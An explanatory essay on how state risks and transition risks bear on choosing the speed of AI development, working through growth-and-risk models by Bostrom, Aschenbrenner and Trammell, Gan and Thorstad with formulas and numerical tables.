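# State risk and transition risk in choosing the speed of AI development

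## What state risks and transition risks are

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Asteroids, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence could each conceivably cause one. Researchers classify these threats partly by how the danger depends on time. A state risk accumulates the longer humanity stays in a given condition ("state" here means condition, not government). A transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another, and humanity faces it once.

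The distinction matters for how fast technology, and AI in particular, should advance. People who think the world is in a dangerous state and could move to a safer one have a reason to hurry, while people who think the danger lies in the transition itself have a reason to prepare, and perhaps to slow down. Much of the disagreement over the pace of AI is about how much of the risk is of each kind.

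### Three examples and the origin of the terms

An asteroid could strike the Earth in any year, so without a defence, the chance of a strike grows with the length of time considered. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the risk of existential catastrophe is about one in a million per century from asteroids and about one in 10,000 per century from all natural hazards together. These figures are per century because any estimate of a state risk has to specify a length of time.

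A standing nuclear arsenal poses the same kind of risk, although people built it. A war or a fatal false alarm is unlikely on any given day, but the cumulative risk grows the longer the arsenal exists.

The first use of an untested technology carries a transition risk. Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. If they had been wrong, the catastrophe would have happened at the moment of the test. Running the test faster would not have reduced the risk, and delaying it by a year would have helped only if someone had spent the year checking the calculations.

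The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the two kinds of risk in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he calls the second "step risk". He defines a state risk as one that depends directly on how long a system stays in a state. A step risk is "a discrete risk associated with some necessary or desirable transition", and it vanishes once the transition is over. In his examples, the longer a soldier keeps his head above the parapet, the more likely a sniper is to hit him, but running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the risk.

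Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk*, though the entry also lists a 2013 piece by Nick Beckstead that touches on it. Ord used the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), replacing "step risk" with "transition risk", which is now the more common name. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord about the book, described state risks as those to meet "as fast as possible" and transition risks as those to manage "as sustainably as possible". Ord replied without using either label, picturing humanity walking along a narrow ledge, with a cliff on one side and a drop on the other, through the most dangerous stretch it will ever meet. This image has elements of both kinds of risk, because every minute on the ledge adds danger and humanity has to cross it to reach safety.

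Economists who model growth and catastrophe have since borrowed the terms. In Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, as summarised by Goff (2025), state risk is the risk that applies for each unit of time at a fixed level of technology. This definition is slightly narrower than Bostrom's, because the "state" is only a technology level, and it makes the mathematics easier.

Human-made risks can be state risks. Bostrom gives nuclear war as an example of a state risk, because the longer the world goes on without any authority above its governments, the greater the cumulative chance of a thermonuclear war. The EA Forum entry roughly equates state risks with natural risks and transition risks with human-made ones. It infers that most existential risk comes from moving to new states, because Ord attributes far more of the total to human activity than to nature. This inference is shaky,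 because knowing that most risk is human-made doesn't tell us how much of it accumulates over time.

### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and survival

To compare a danger that drips with one that strikes once, one needs a common unit. The hazard rate is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet; Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the term in this sense. Adding up the hazard rate over a stretch of time gives the cumulative risk, X. The chance of coming through that stretch alive, S, follows from it:

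S = e^(−X)

The formula is exponential because humanity has to survive every moment of the period. If the period is divided into short intervals, the chance of surviving each one is about one minus the hazard rate times the length of the interval. Multiplying these chances gives the chance of surviving the whole period, and as the intervals shrink, the product approaches e raised to the power of minus X, the summed hazard. X is close to the probability of catastrophe when it is small, but overstates it when it is large, because X can grow without limit and a probability cannot exceed one.

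If the world carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year for a century, X is 0.001 times 100, or 0.1, and S is about 0.905, so the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. A single gamble with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is a spike in the hazard that adds about 0.105 to X. The two risks are almost equal in size, but shortening the period affects them quite differently. In the table, the gamble falls somewhere within the period and its odds stay fixed.

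| Length of the period | State risk only (0.1% a year) | Single 10% gamble only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 9.5% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 10% | 14.4% |
| 25 years | 2.5% | 10% | 12.2% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 10% | 10.9% |

Moving faster can reduce the state risk to almost nothing, but the total risk will still be at least 10 percent because of the transition risk. Reducing the total further requires making the transition itself safer.

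### What Bostrom inferred about speed

Bostrom asked readers to imagine a lever that speeds up or slows down the large-scale development of human technology and of political and cultural structures, while everyday life continues at its ordinary pace. This last condition is essential because if the lever sped up everything, including asteroids and everyday life, the same events would happen in the same order and only the units of time would differ.

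Bostrom concluded that, as far as state risks go, one should speed up development, since a faster passage leaves less time for the hazard to add up. Growth models have since made this precise, and *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive. But Bostrom added the condition that humanity must have a realistic prospect of reaching a later era in which existential risk is much lower. Without such an era, speed has no lasting benefit, because a hazard of 0.1 percent a year that never falls leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand.

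The speed of AI development affects transition risks only indirectly, through how well prepared humanity is when it reaches the transition. Bostrom leaned towards delay. He wrote in 2014 that if technology froze in its present condition, an existential catastrophe within a decade or so would be very unlikely, so postponing everything by ten years would add little risk and might leave people much better prepared for the dangerous transitions ahead. He limited this claim to times when state risk is low. A ten-year delay would be a bad choice if the annual risk had already risen.

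In 2022, McAleese guessed that a year of research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, lowers the risk from the first superintelligent system by about one percentage point. On Ord's figures, a year's exposure to natural hazards adds about 0.0001 percentage points of risk. If those were the only two quantities that mattered, delay would reduce total risk even if McAleese's guess were a thousand times too high. But human-made risks are much larger than natural ones, and on McAleese's guess a year's delay increases total risk once it adds more than about one percentage point of other risk.

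Bostrom also distinguished delay from preparation. Suppose that a coming weapon will give every later war a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation. Preparing for it means learning to avoid war, which people do largely through experience. That takes calendar time, so slower development helps. Other problems can be solved by ingenuity, and for those a shorter period with better minds or tools might serve as well as a longer one. Which type of problem a given transition poses is an empirical question, and the answer can reverse the advice on whether to slow down.

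One objection disputes the premise that present state risk is low. *Superintelligence 27*, the notes from an online reading group on this part of *Superintelligence*, reports an argument by Kenzi Amodei from the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, but no one has seen a civilisation spreading through space from any of them, so some step between a bare star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of us, it is probably something that destroys civilisations without leaving signs visible from afar. A runaway AI that colonised the galaxy would be visible, so the danger more likely comes before AI. If that danger builds up with time, delaying AI is riskier than Bostrom thought.

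The argument rests on a series of guesses. The hard step may lie behind us, perhaps in the origin of life, and one participant in the discussion pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving the planet. Even if we accept the argument, it raises the estimate for all early dangers together, including one-time transitions that moving faster would not make safer. So it is little more than a reason to be less certain of Bostrom's estimate of state risk.

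### Why superintelligence falls on both sides

Bostrom's leading example of a transition risk is the creation of superintelligence, which he defines as machine intelligence that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. He argued that if AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence quickly, the danger depends on what people prepared beforehand and hardly at all on whether the change takes twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

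Superintelligence could also end other risks. A system that did what its makers intended could deflect asteroids, contain pandemics and, under some arrangements, remove the rivalry between states that makes great wars possible. McAleese therefore draws total risk over time as a slow slope up to the arrival of superintelligence, then a sudden jump, then a flat line. The line is flat because by then either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned system is preventing any further one. In the terms used above, superintelligence may bring the hazard rate close to zero after the jump.

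This gives an argument for haste that holds even if the spike is large. Bostrom also considered nanotechnology dangerous. If it arrives before superintelligence, humanity faces both dangers in turn, but if superintelligence arrives first, humanity faces that risk and can then use the new system to help manage nanotechnology. So the order of arrival may matter more than the date. But Bostrom noted that "sooner is better" arguments assume that creating superintelligence is equally risky whenever it happens. A later date may be better if the risk falls as researchers learn to control such systems, and he thought it would fall a good deal over several decades.

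The choice of speed matters most to someone who counts all future generations equally, because an existential catastrophe would eliminate every later generation along with the present one. A few decades of delay would be a very small loss by comparison. Someone who counts only people now alive has an extra reason to favor speed, since many of them will die within the century and advanced technology might save some of them.

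### Most technologies carry both

Whether a risk counts as a state risk or a transition risk depends on the timescale. The first atomic bomb test, in 1945, posed a transition risk, and nuclear weapons have posed a state risk ever since. Over centuries, even that state risk could count as a transition risk if humanity eventually learns to live safely with these weapons or gets rid of them.

With AI the two kinds can run at the same time. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a period of rapid progress that lasts 18 months at full speed, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. State risk accrues for every month at a given level of capability, because a model in use has repeated opportunities to cause harm. Step risk accrues for every unit of capability gained, because training a stronger model is dangerous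 in itself, however long it takes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) expresses the same structure as a hazard rate with two terms:

hazard rate = h(F) + k(F) × (speed at which F rises)

F is capability, h is the state hazard at that capability, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Doubling the speed doubles the rate of step hazard but halves the time it lasts, so the total step hazard stays the same. The total state hazard falls by half because each level of capability lasts half as long.

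In the paper's baseline scenario, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. This corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39, to which state risk and transition risk contribute equally. Either one alone would give a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. If developers took twice as long at every level and learned nothing about safety in the extra time, the state risk would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 88 percent. In the scenario, however, a year of safety research multiplies both kinds of hazard at every later level by about 0.36, which is enough for the slower pace to lower the chance of catastrophe instead. Gan presents such numbers as a scenario built on judgments about risk, not as estimates, and they are best read that way.

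The two-term formula assumes, as Bostrom did with his minefield, that the step hazard per unit of capability doesn't depend on speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider this case. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, they write that running dangerous experiments sooner leaves cumulative risk unchanged, while permanent stagnation can lower transition risk because the advanced experiments never happen. They add that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. Even then, as long as any state risk exists, the growth rate with the lowest total risk is above zero.

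## Why passing through a dangerous state faster lowers total risk

The argument for speed is easiest to follow in a world with state risk and no transition risk, which is where Aschenbrenner and Trammell begin their 2024 paper. The hazard rate in that world depends only on the level of technology, A. They keep the term in Gan's two-term formula for the level of capability and drop the term for how fast it rises.

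"Technology" in this model covers everything people know how to do that affects the danger. A society that can engineer pathogens may also be able to spot new diseases early, make vaccines and enforce quarantines. The hazard rate at technology level A, written δ(A), is the net effect of these abilities, so it can rise or fall as technology advances, but it always stays above zero. Technology grows without limit along a fixed path, and nobody chooses how careful to be until the paper adds such decisions later.

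### Adding up risk by level instead of by year

In this notation, cumulative risk over all future time is

X = ∫ δ(A) dt

The effect of speed is hard to see when risk is added up over time, because going faster changes the level of technology at every later date. So Aschenbrenner and Trammell add up the same risk over levels of technology instead.

Let Ȧ be the speed of progress, in levels per year. During the interval dt, technology rises by dA = Ȧ dt, so a rise of dA takes a time of dt = dA/Ȧ. Putting this in place of dt gives

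X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

where the sum now runs from today's level upwards. The time humanity spends at each level is 1/Ȧ, and the hazard it faces there is δ(A). Their product is the risk at that level, so doubling the speed halves it. If the hazard rate is 0.5 percent a year and technology rises by two levels a year, each level lasts six months and adds 0.0025 to X. At four levels a year, each adds 0.00125.

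Under the formula, halving the hazard at a level reduces risk exactly as much as doubling the speed through it. A safety rule that slows progress therefore lowers the risk at that level only if it cuts the hazard by a larger percentage than it cuts speed. A rule that cuts the hazard by 30 percent and slows all progress by 10 percent multiplies the risk by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so it is worth having. A rule that cuts the hazard by 10 percent and slows progress by 30 percent multiplies the risk by about 1.29. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accordingly say that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, and they favour well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress.

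### An illustrative example

As a made-up example, suppose humanity needs fifty years to cross a first stage of technology, with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, and another fifty to cross a second, with a rate of 0.5 percent. After that the hazard rate is zero. X is then 50 × 0.001 + 50 × 0.005 = 0.30, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.30), or about 74 percent.

If humanity crosses the second stage twice as fast, that stage takes 25 years and adds 0.125 to X instead of 0.25. Survival rises to 84 percent, even though each year in the second stage is as dangerous as before. Doubling the speed in the first stage as well adds only another two percentage points, because the hazard there is lower. In general, a year at double speed lowers X by the annual hazard at the current level, which is 0.005 in the second stage and 0.001 in the first.

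| Chance of surviving to year | Original speed | Second stage twice as fast | Both stages twice as fast | Stop for good in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 95% | 86% | 95% |
| 75 | 84% | 84% | 86% | 93% |
| 100 | 74% | 84% | 86% | 90% |
| 300 | 74% | 84% | 86% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 84% | 86% | 37% |

### Which kinds of speeding up lower the total

A temporary acceleration is faster progress over some range of technology levels, after which progress returns to its old pace but technology stays permanently ahead of its former schedule. In the extreme case, technology jumps straight from one level to a higher one, and humanity skips the risk of all the levels in between. Aschenbrenner and Trammell describe such a jump as a leap forward in time, which removes a section of the future hazard curve and makes the rest arrive sooner. If X is finite, any temporary acceleration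 lowers it.

A temporary rise in the level of technology can increase total risk. Suppose that in year 45 of the example the world reaches the second stage five years early. If it keeps that lead, it also reaches safety five years early, which removes five years at 0.1 percent annual risk and lowers X from 0.30 to 0.295. If progress then slows so that safety arrives on the original date, the world spends five years at 0.5 percent that it would have spent at 0.1 percent, and X rises to 0.32. A temporary lead would lower X if the level reached early were safer than the scheduled one. So a burst of progress that brings dangerous technology forward reduces total risk only if the lead lasts until the danger has passed.

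A permanent acceleration raises the speed at every level from some point on. It lowers X, the hazard rate added up over time, whenever X is finite, and it can sometimes make survival possible where it was impossible before. Suppose the annual hazard rate is 1 percent divided by A, and A starts at 1. If A rises by 0.02 every year, the hazard rate falls towards zero, but so slowly that X grows without limit. The chance of survival is 22 percent after a thousand years and 7 percent after ten thousand, and it keeps shrinking. If A instead grows by 2 percent a year, compounding, X levels off at 0.5 and the chance of surviving forever is 61 percent.

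Speeding up can make an infinite total risk finite only if the speed-up itself keeps growing. Raising the steady increase from 0.02 to 0.04 a year doubles the speed at every level, which halves the total risk but still leaves it infinite.

### Why the danger can rise first

In the example, the fastest path would look like a mistake in year 50. Humanity would have passed through both stages by then with an 86 percent chance of survival, against 95 percent at the original speed. The fastest path has the lower chance of survival from year 25 to year 70 because it reaches the dangerous second stage sooner. After year 70, the original path has the lower chance, since it still has thirty years of danger ahead at that point.

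Aschenbrenner and Trammell work through a similar case in which the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and rises by 2 percent a year. In their simulation, it peaks in about 25 years and then declines because a richer society spends more on safety. They then suppose that technology leaps ten years ahead overnight, which raises the hazard rate by about a fifth, to 0.122 percent. On these figures, the chance of catastrophe within the next decade rises from about 1.1 to 1.3 percent. But the leap also removes ten years from the dangerous period, which lowers the cumulative hazard, X, by about 0.011. As a result, the chance of long-run survival, about 65 percent without the leap, rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

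Leaping ahead by a decade avoids ten years of risk at about 0.1 percent a year, which raises the chance of survival by less than one percentage point. Someone could reasonably give up that gain for any safety measure that raises the chance of survival by more. Speed matters much more in the example above, where the second stage has a hazard rate of 0.5 percent.

In an earlier solo paper, Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth during a dangerous period raises risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. In slides for a January 2025 talk, he and Trammell ask whether risky growth is therefore an "illusion". The extra near-term risk is real, and the people alive at the time bear it, but a rising hazard rate does not necessarily mean that total risk is rising too.

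### Why stopping for good ends in catastrophe

If technology stops at level A for ever, the hazard rate stays at δ(A), and the chance of surviving t years is e^(−δ(A)t). For any positive hazard rate, this chance falls towards zero as t grows. In the example, stopping in the first stage gives a 90 percent chance of surviving the first century. The chance of surviving 300 years is 74 percent, the same as for going through both stages at the original speed. After that, the chance of survival is lower with stopping, and it keeps falling.

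A collapse that set technology back would not lower total risk. Aschenbrenner and Trammell imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisation and biological hazards of the past century again. In the formula, technology would pass the same levels twice, and each pass would add its own risk. If humanity had a 74 percent chance of surviving each pass, it would have about a 5 percent chance of surviving ten.

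According to the abstract of the December 2025 version of Aschenbrenner and Trammell's paper, much of the economic literature on the trade-off between growth and existential risk assumes that stagnation is perfectly safe. Under that assumption, stopping growth always eliminates the remaining risk, so the benefits of any further growth have to outweigh the risk it adds. If risky technology already exists, the trade-off begins only above the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk. Below that rate, growing a little faster both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk.

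The model leaves out transition risk, and many readers find it hard to believe that stopping could be so dangerous. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online post on an early draft of the model, raised two objections about transition risk. He expected the hazard rate to drop near zero if growth halted for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies. He also doubted that an instant jump to the end of growth would avoid nearly all the danger.

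The online essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* agrees that people often wrongly assume freezing technology would also freeze society in its present condition. But it argues that stasis is not always more dangerous than progress. It adds that someone can accept that stasis has risks and still debate whether to accelerate, to develop some technologies ahead of others, or to shut AI down.

### How far ahead one looks

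The table shows that people who agree on every hazard rate can still favor different choices, because the best choice depends on how long they want humanity to survive. Stopping in the first stage gives a 90 percent chance of surviving the next hundred years, against 86 percent for the fastest path. For survival over a thousand years or more, the best choice is to pass through as fast as possible.

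Stopping adds risk at a rate of δ per year, and passing through adds a total risk of X, so stopping is the better choice over any horizon shorter than X/δ years, provided the passage would be finished by then. At the original speed in the example, this threshold is 0.30/0.001, or 300 years. On the fastest path it is 150 years, so speeding up the passage also weakens the case for stopping.

A more dangerous second stage delays the date at which passing through becomes safer than stopping. A commenter on the online post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* considered a world that starts at low risk and would have to climb a "risk mountain" to reach safety on the far side. With advanced AI in mind, he suggested that stopping might be better if the peak is high enough. If the second stage carries a hazard rate of 5 percent a year instead of 0.5, the chance of getting through both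 stages at the original speed is about 8 percent, and stopping in the first stage remains safer for 2,550 years. Over all time the model still favours passing through, because the chance of surviving in the first stage eventually falls toward zero. But many people who care about the distant future would hesitate to take a 92 percent chance of catastrophe within a century to avoid one spread over several millennia.

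The same problem can trap successive generations. Suppose that each generation cares only about the century ahead. If standing still gives it a 90 percent chance of surviving that century and pressing on gives it a lower chance, it will stand still. After ten such choices, the chance that humanity has survived is 37 percent, and humanity is no closer to safety. Stopping for a hundred years and then resuming does less harm, but it still adds 0.1 to X and reduces long-run survival from 74 to 67 percent.

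This model thus reverses the usual association between concern for the long term and caution about technology. Aschenbrenner and Trammell note in their slides that it is concern for the short term that can motivate slowing down. Their calculation leaves out the benefits of new technology for people now alive, so a short horizon is a clear reason to stop only for someone who considers existential risk alone.

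"All time" also needs a limit in practice, because natural hazards would eventually end even a perfectly careful civilisation. Aschenbrenner and Trammell cite an estimate that the natural hazard rate is below one in 870,000 a year, and they leave natural risk out of the model. If humanity could stop at a human-made hazard rate that low, stopping would beat the original path for about 260,000 years. The proof that stagnation ends in catastrophe would still hold, but it would matter little to any decision. The strength of the case against stopping therefore depends on how dangerous present technology is.

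### What the result assumes

The first assumption is that all technologies that affect the hazard speed up together. Gan observes that Aschenbrenner and Trammell treat technology as one-dimensional and so study its speed, while his model also covers its direction. If AI capabilities speed up but protective measures don't, the formula no longer applies, and faster development can add risk.

The second assumption is that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, not on the speed of progress or the date. In Gan's models both matter, because safety research makes later systems less dangerous. In a scenario based on forecasters' judgments in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard of every later model about every 2.9 months. The figure is a fitted value, and Gan stresses that nobody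 has measured how productive safety research is.

Without that learning, slower development raises total risk, as in Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model. When Gan keeps the learning and assumes that all the hazard is transition risk, slowing down never raises total risk. Between these two cases, the effect of slowing down depends on whether knowledge grows fast enough to outweigh the extra exposure.

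Learning also weakens the result about stagnation. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause freezes capability, and the state hazard continues but falls as safety knowledge grows. If the hazard keeps halving at regular intervals, its total stays finite even over an endless pause. Suppose the world in the example stops in the first stage and safety work halves the 0.1 percent hazard every fifty years. X then never exceeds 0.072, and the chance of surviving forever is 93 percent, higher than on any of the moving paths. Stopping is safer than the original path whenever the hazard halves at least once every 208 years.

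This doesn't contradict Aschenbrenner and Trammell, because their "technology" includes protective knowledge, which stagnation would also freeze. Their proof therefore applies to a world that stops learning altogether, not to a policy that halts dangerous capabilities while safety research continues. It is also unclear how long research on a frozen technology could keep halving the hazard. If the hazard stopped falling at any level above zero, catastrophe would again be certain eventually.

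The third assumption is that the world is already on a path to a safe state, so that X is finite. This is disputed. For X to be finite, the hazard rate has to fall towards zero, and fast enough, as the example with slow steady growth showed.

If X is infinite, the chance of surviving forever is zero, with or without a temporary acceleration. If there is a safe state, acceleration improves the odds of reaching it. Aschenbrenner and Trammell therefore conclude that, in this model, speeding up all technology cannot reduce the chance of long-run survival.

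That argument is sound for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives for ever. If catastrophe is certain, its timing still matters, and Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge that acceleration can then shorten the life expectancy of civilisation. If the second stage in the example never ended and its hazard stayed at 0.5 percent a year, humanity could expect to last about 239 more years at the original speed. Crossing the first stage twice as fast would cut this to about 220 years, while staying in the first stage for ever would extend it to 1,000.

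## Whether a safe state lies ahead

Speed improves humanity's long-run chances only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, and falls fast enough. People who expect this often describe the present as a "time of perils", in which existential risk is high but will become very low if humanity survives. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds inventing technologies that could destroy them. Some would learn to limit the dangers and survive, and others would perish.

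The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that the usual reasons for believing a safe state lies ahead are weak. He is writing about how much it is worth doing to reduce existential risk and doesn't discuss how fast technology should advance. But if he is right, the main premise of the case for speed is poorly supported.

### How short the danger must be, and how safe the aftermath

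Thorstad starts with a world in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk stays at 20 percent a century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, the future is worth four centuries like ours. If it stays at 0.1 percent, the future is worth 999. Permanently high risk means the future is likely to be short, which weakens the case for large sacrifices to protect it. Even removing all the risk from this century would add only one century's worth of value, because the risk would return in the next.

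The time of perils changes the calculation. Suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops for good to a much lower level. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth roughly

f · r · (1 − r)^(N−1) · V

where V is the value of a future that begins at the lower risk. The product f · r is the risk that the action removes, and (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. The table gives Thorstad's results for an action that cuts this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent, measured in centuries like the present one. The second column follows from his assumptions.

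| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Value if later risk is 1% a century | If 0.1% | If 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

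With the same numbers, getting through the dangerous period one century sooner multiplies the chance of reaching safety by 1.25, however long the period is. If the period lasts two centuries, the chance rises from 64 to 80 percent. If it lasts 50 centuries, the chance rises from about one in 70,000 to one in 56,000, a gain too small to matter much.

The length of the dangerous period matters here only because Thorstad assumes such a high risk per century. At 0.5 percent per century, the chance of surviving fifty centuries would be 78 percent. The total risk before reaching safety is what matters, so a long period can be acceptable if the risk per century is low.

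### Why the risk might not fall

People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall needs to explain why.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom, which has grown more slowly than its power, will catch up. Thorstad finds this too vague and tries to make it precise. For example, if humanity became more united, governments would weigh everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. But for a country with 5 percent of the world's population, uniting the world would raise the stakes only twentyfold, and for India and China, with more than 15 percent each, less than sevenfold. The hypothesis requires a far larger fall in risk. Thorstad also does not expect governments to become much more patient than their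 voters, who would probably remove them from office.

His calculation probably understates the effect of unity. Besides having more motive to deal with other dangers, a united world would have much less reason to build weapons against itself.

Settling other planets is another candidate. It would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but by Ord's estimates natural risks are a tiny share of the total. An engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence could probably reach Mars too. Settlements many light years apart might have years of warning, but they are thousands of years in the future, too late to keep the dangerous period short.

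Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most for AI policy, that AI itself could end the time of perils. Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* because it raises too many questions for one paper. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, likewise claims only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak.

### A standing risk or a few crossings

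Some of Thorstad's critics in online debates object to measuring risk by the century at all. They think most of the danger from AI comes from a transition that humanity makes once, at an unknown date. Suppose one such transition lies ahead, with a one-in-three chance of occurring in each century until it does, and a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk for the coming century is then about 17 percent.

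Assuming the same 17 percent risk for every later century gives about a one in 80 million chance of surviving a hundred centuries. The true chance is just over 50 percent, because the transition happens only once. As estimated today, the risk in the eleventh century from now is 0.3 percent. A high risk this century is therefore consistent with both a future that is almost certainly short and one that has about an even chance of being very long.

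In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Trammell noted that Ord's risk figure for the century consists mostly of risk from technologies Ord expects to arrive later in the century, so the hazard rate today is much lower. Trammell guessed that if today's rate were 1 percent a century, halting growth would reduce it only to about 0.8 percent, because most of the risk would come from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles.

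Nuclear weapons are the hard case for the critics, because their invention was a transition that left behind a danger that has lasted eighty years. If later inventions do the same, each successful transition raises the level of state risk, and humanity faces the kind of future Thorstad describes. Counting transitions corrects the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk will be small.

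Another reply is that there is no good evidence for the alternatives either. One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* compared two stories that fit the historical record. In both, risk was low for most of history and has recently jumped. In one it then stays high until humanity dies out, and in the other it falls again. The commenter saw no reason to think the second much less likely, and noted that most sudden dangers in a person's life, such as an infection or a gunshot wound, either kill the person or pass.

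A second commenter answered that Thorstad doubts only that the risk will fall both soon and very far. Many simple patterns, including steady trends, rare jumps and slow oscillations, would keep the risk high. The first commenter accepted part of this. The second commenter also thought such abstract comparisons were of little use if they ignored the technologies that cause the risk, which seems right.

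The time of perils can matter even if it is unlikely. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance to the most favourable case in the table, and ignores every other possibility, still values the action at 16 centuries. The point is stronger for speed, because in the previous section's model, accelerating all technology together cannot lower the chance of long-run survival. A person who cares only about that chance should therefore plan for the worlds in which safety is reachable. Anyone who also cares how long humanity lasts in the other worlds has to count the years humanity could lose there through acceleration.

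### Why richer societies might buy safety

Economists have offered a reason for the reversal that doesn't depend on wisdom. Countries pollute more as they industrialise. Once they are rich, their people value extra goods less and clean air more, so pollution may fall. Economists call this rise and fall an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue that existential risk could follow the same path.

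In their model, the level of technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. A planner who decides for the whole world chooses x, the fraction of this maximum that people actually consume. If x is 1, nobody gives up anything for safety. If x is 0.8, society gives up a fifth of its possible consumption, either by spending on things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky products. The hazard rate is

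δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

The constant δ̄ scales the hazard, α measures how strongly technology raises it, and β measures how strongly restraint lowers it. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. With these values, doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter if technology stays the same. A society that doubles its technology and devotes all the extra output to safety consumes as much as before and faces half the hazard.

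How much a planner will give up depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by half if γ is 1, and by about 65 percent if γ is 1.5. At first, people are poor enough that no sacrifice is worthwhile, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner starts cutting x, and keeps cutting until giving up another 1 percent of consumption would cost as much as the survival it buys. Leaving out a constant, this balance is

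C^(1−γ) = δ · v

where C is consumption and v is now the expected value of civilisation's whole future.

If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard falls exponentially. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and its sum over time still grows without limit. If γ is below 1, the value of the future rises as fast as the left side does, and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Humanity therefore has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ exceeds 1. Aschenbrenner and Trammell use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate in macroeconomics. The result holds at any discount rate, so it doesn't require the planner to care much about the distant future.

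In the 2024 model, technology raises the hazard directly, which answers one of Thorstad's objections. He was criticising an earlier version by Aschenbrenner alone, in which consumption drove the danger. Thorstad objected that technology drives the risks that worry people most, such as engineered pathogens and AI.

His other technical objection, that more safety work does not always produce safety and can create dangers of its own, still holds. Ord and others oppose developing the means to deflect asteroids, because people could also use them to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. This objection casts doubt on whether β exceeds α in the formula. If it doesn't, even devoting every gain in output to safety fails to lower the hazard, and catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero. Aschenbrenner and Trammell assume that β is larger, partly because the speed of growth would otherwise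 make no difference to survival. That is a good reason to study the case, but it isn't evidence that β is larger in reality. In his 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner had already found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows much faster with the size of the economy than safety work can reduce it.

### What the simulation implies

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats its 75th year as the present. Technology grows by 2 percent a year. Aschenbrenner and Trammell chose the remaining values to produce the hazard curve described earlier, which peaks in about 25 years, so the simulation's 65 percent chance of survival illustrates the model and is not a forecast.

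The ten-year leap described earlier adds only about 0.7 percentage points to that chance because more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the hazard peaks and is spread over many centuries. In their long-run formula, the hazard falls after the peak by only about 0.4 percent a year, halving roughly every 170 years. The leap removes only about 2.5 percent of the cumulative risk, which is about 0.43. A safety measure that permanently lowered the hazard by 3 percent would remove slightly more.

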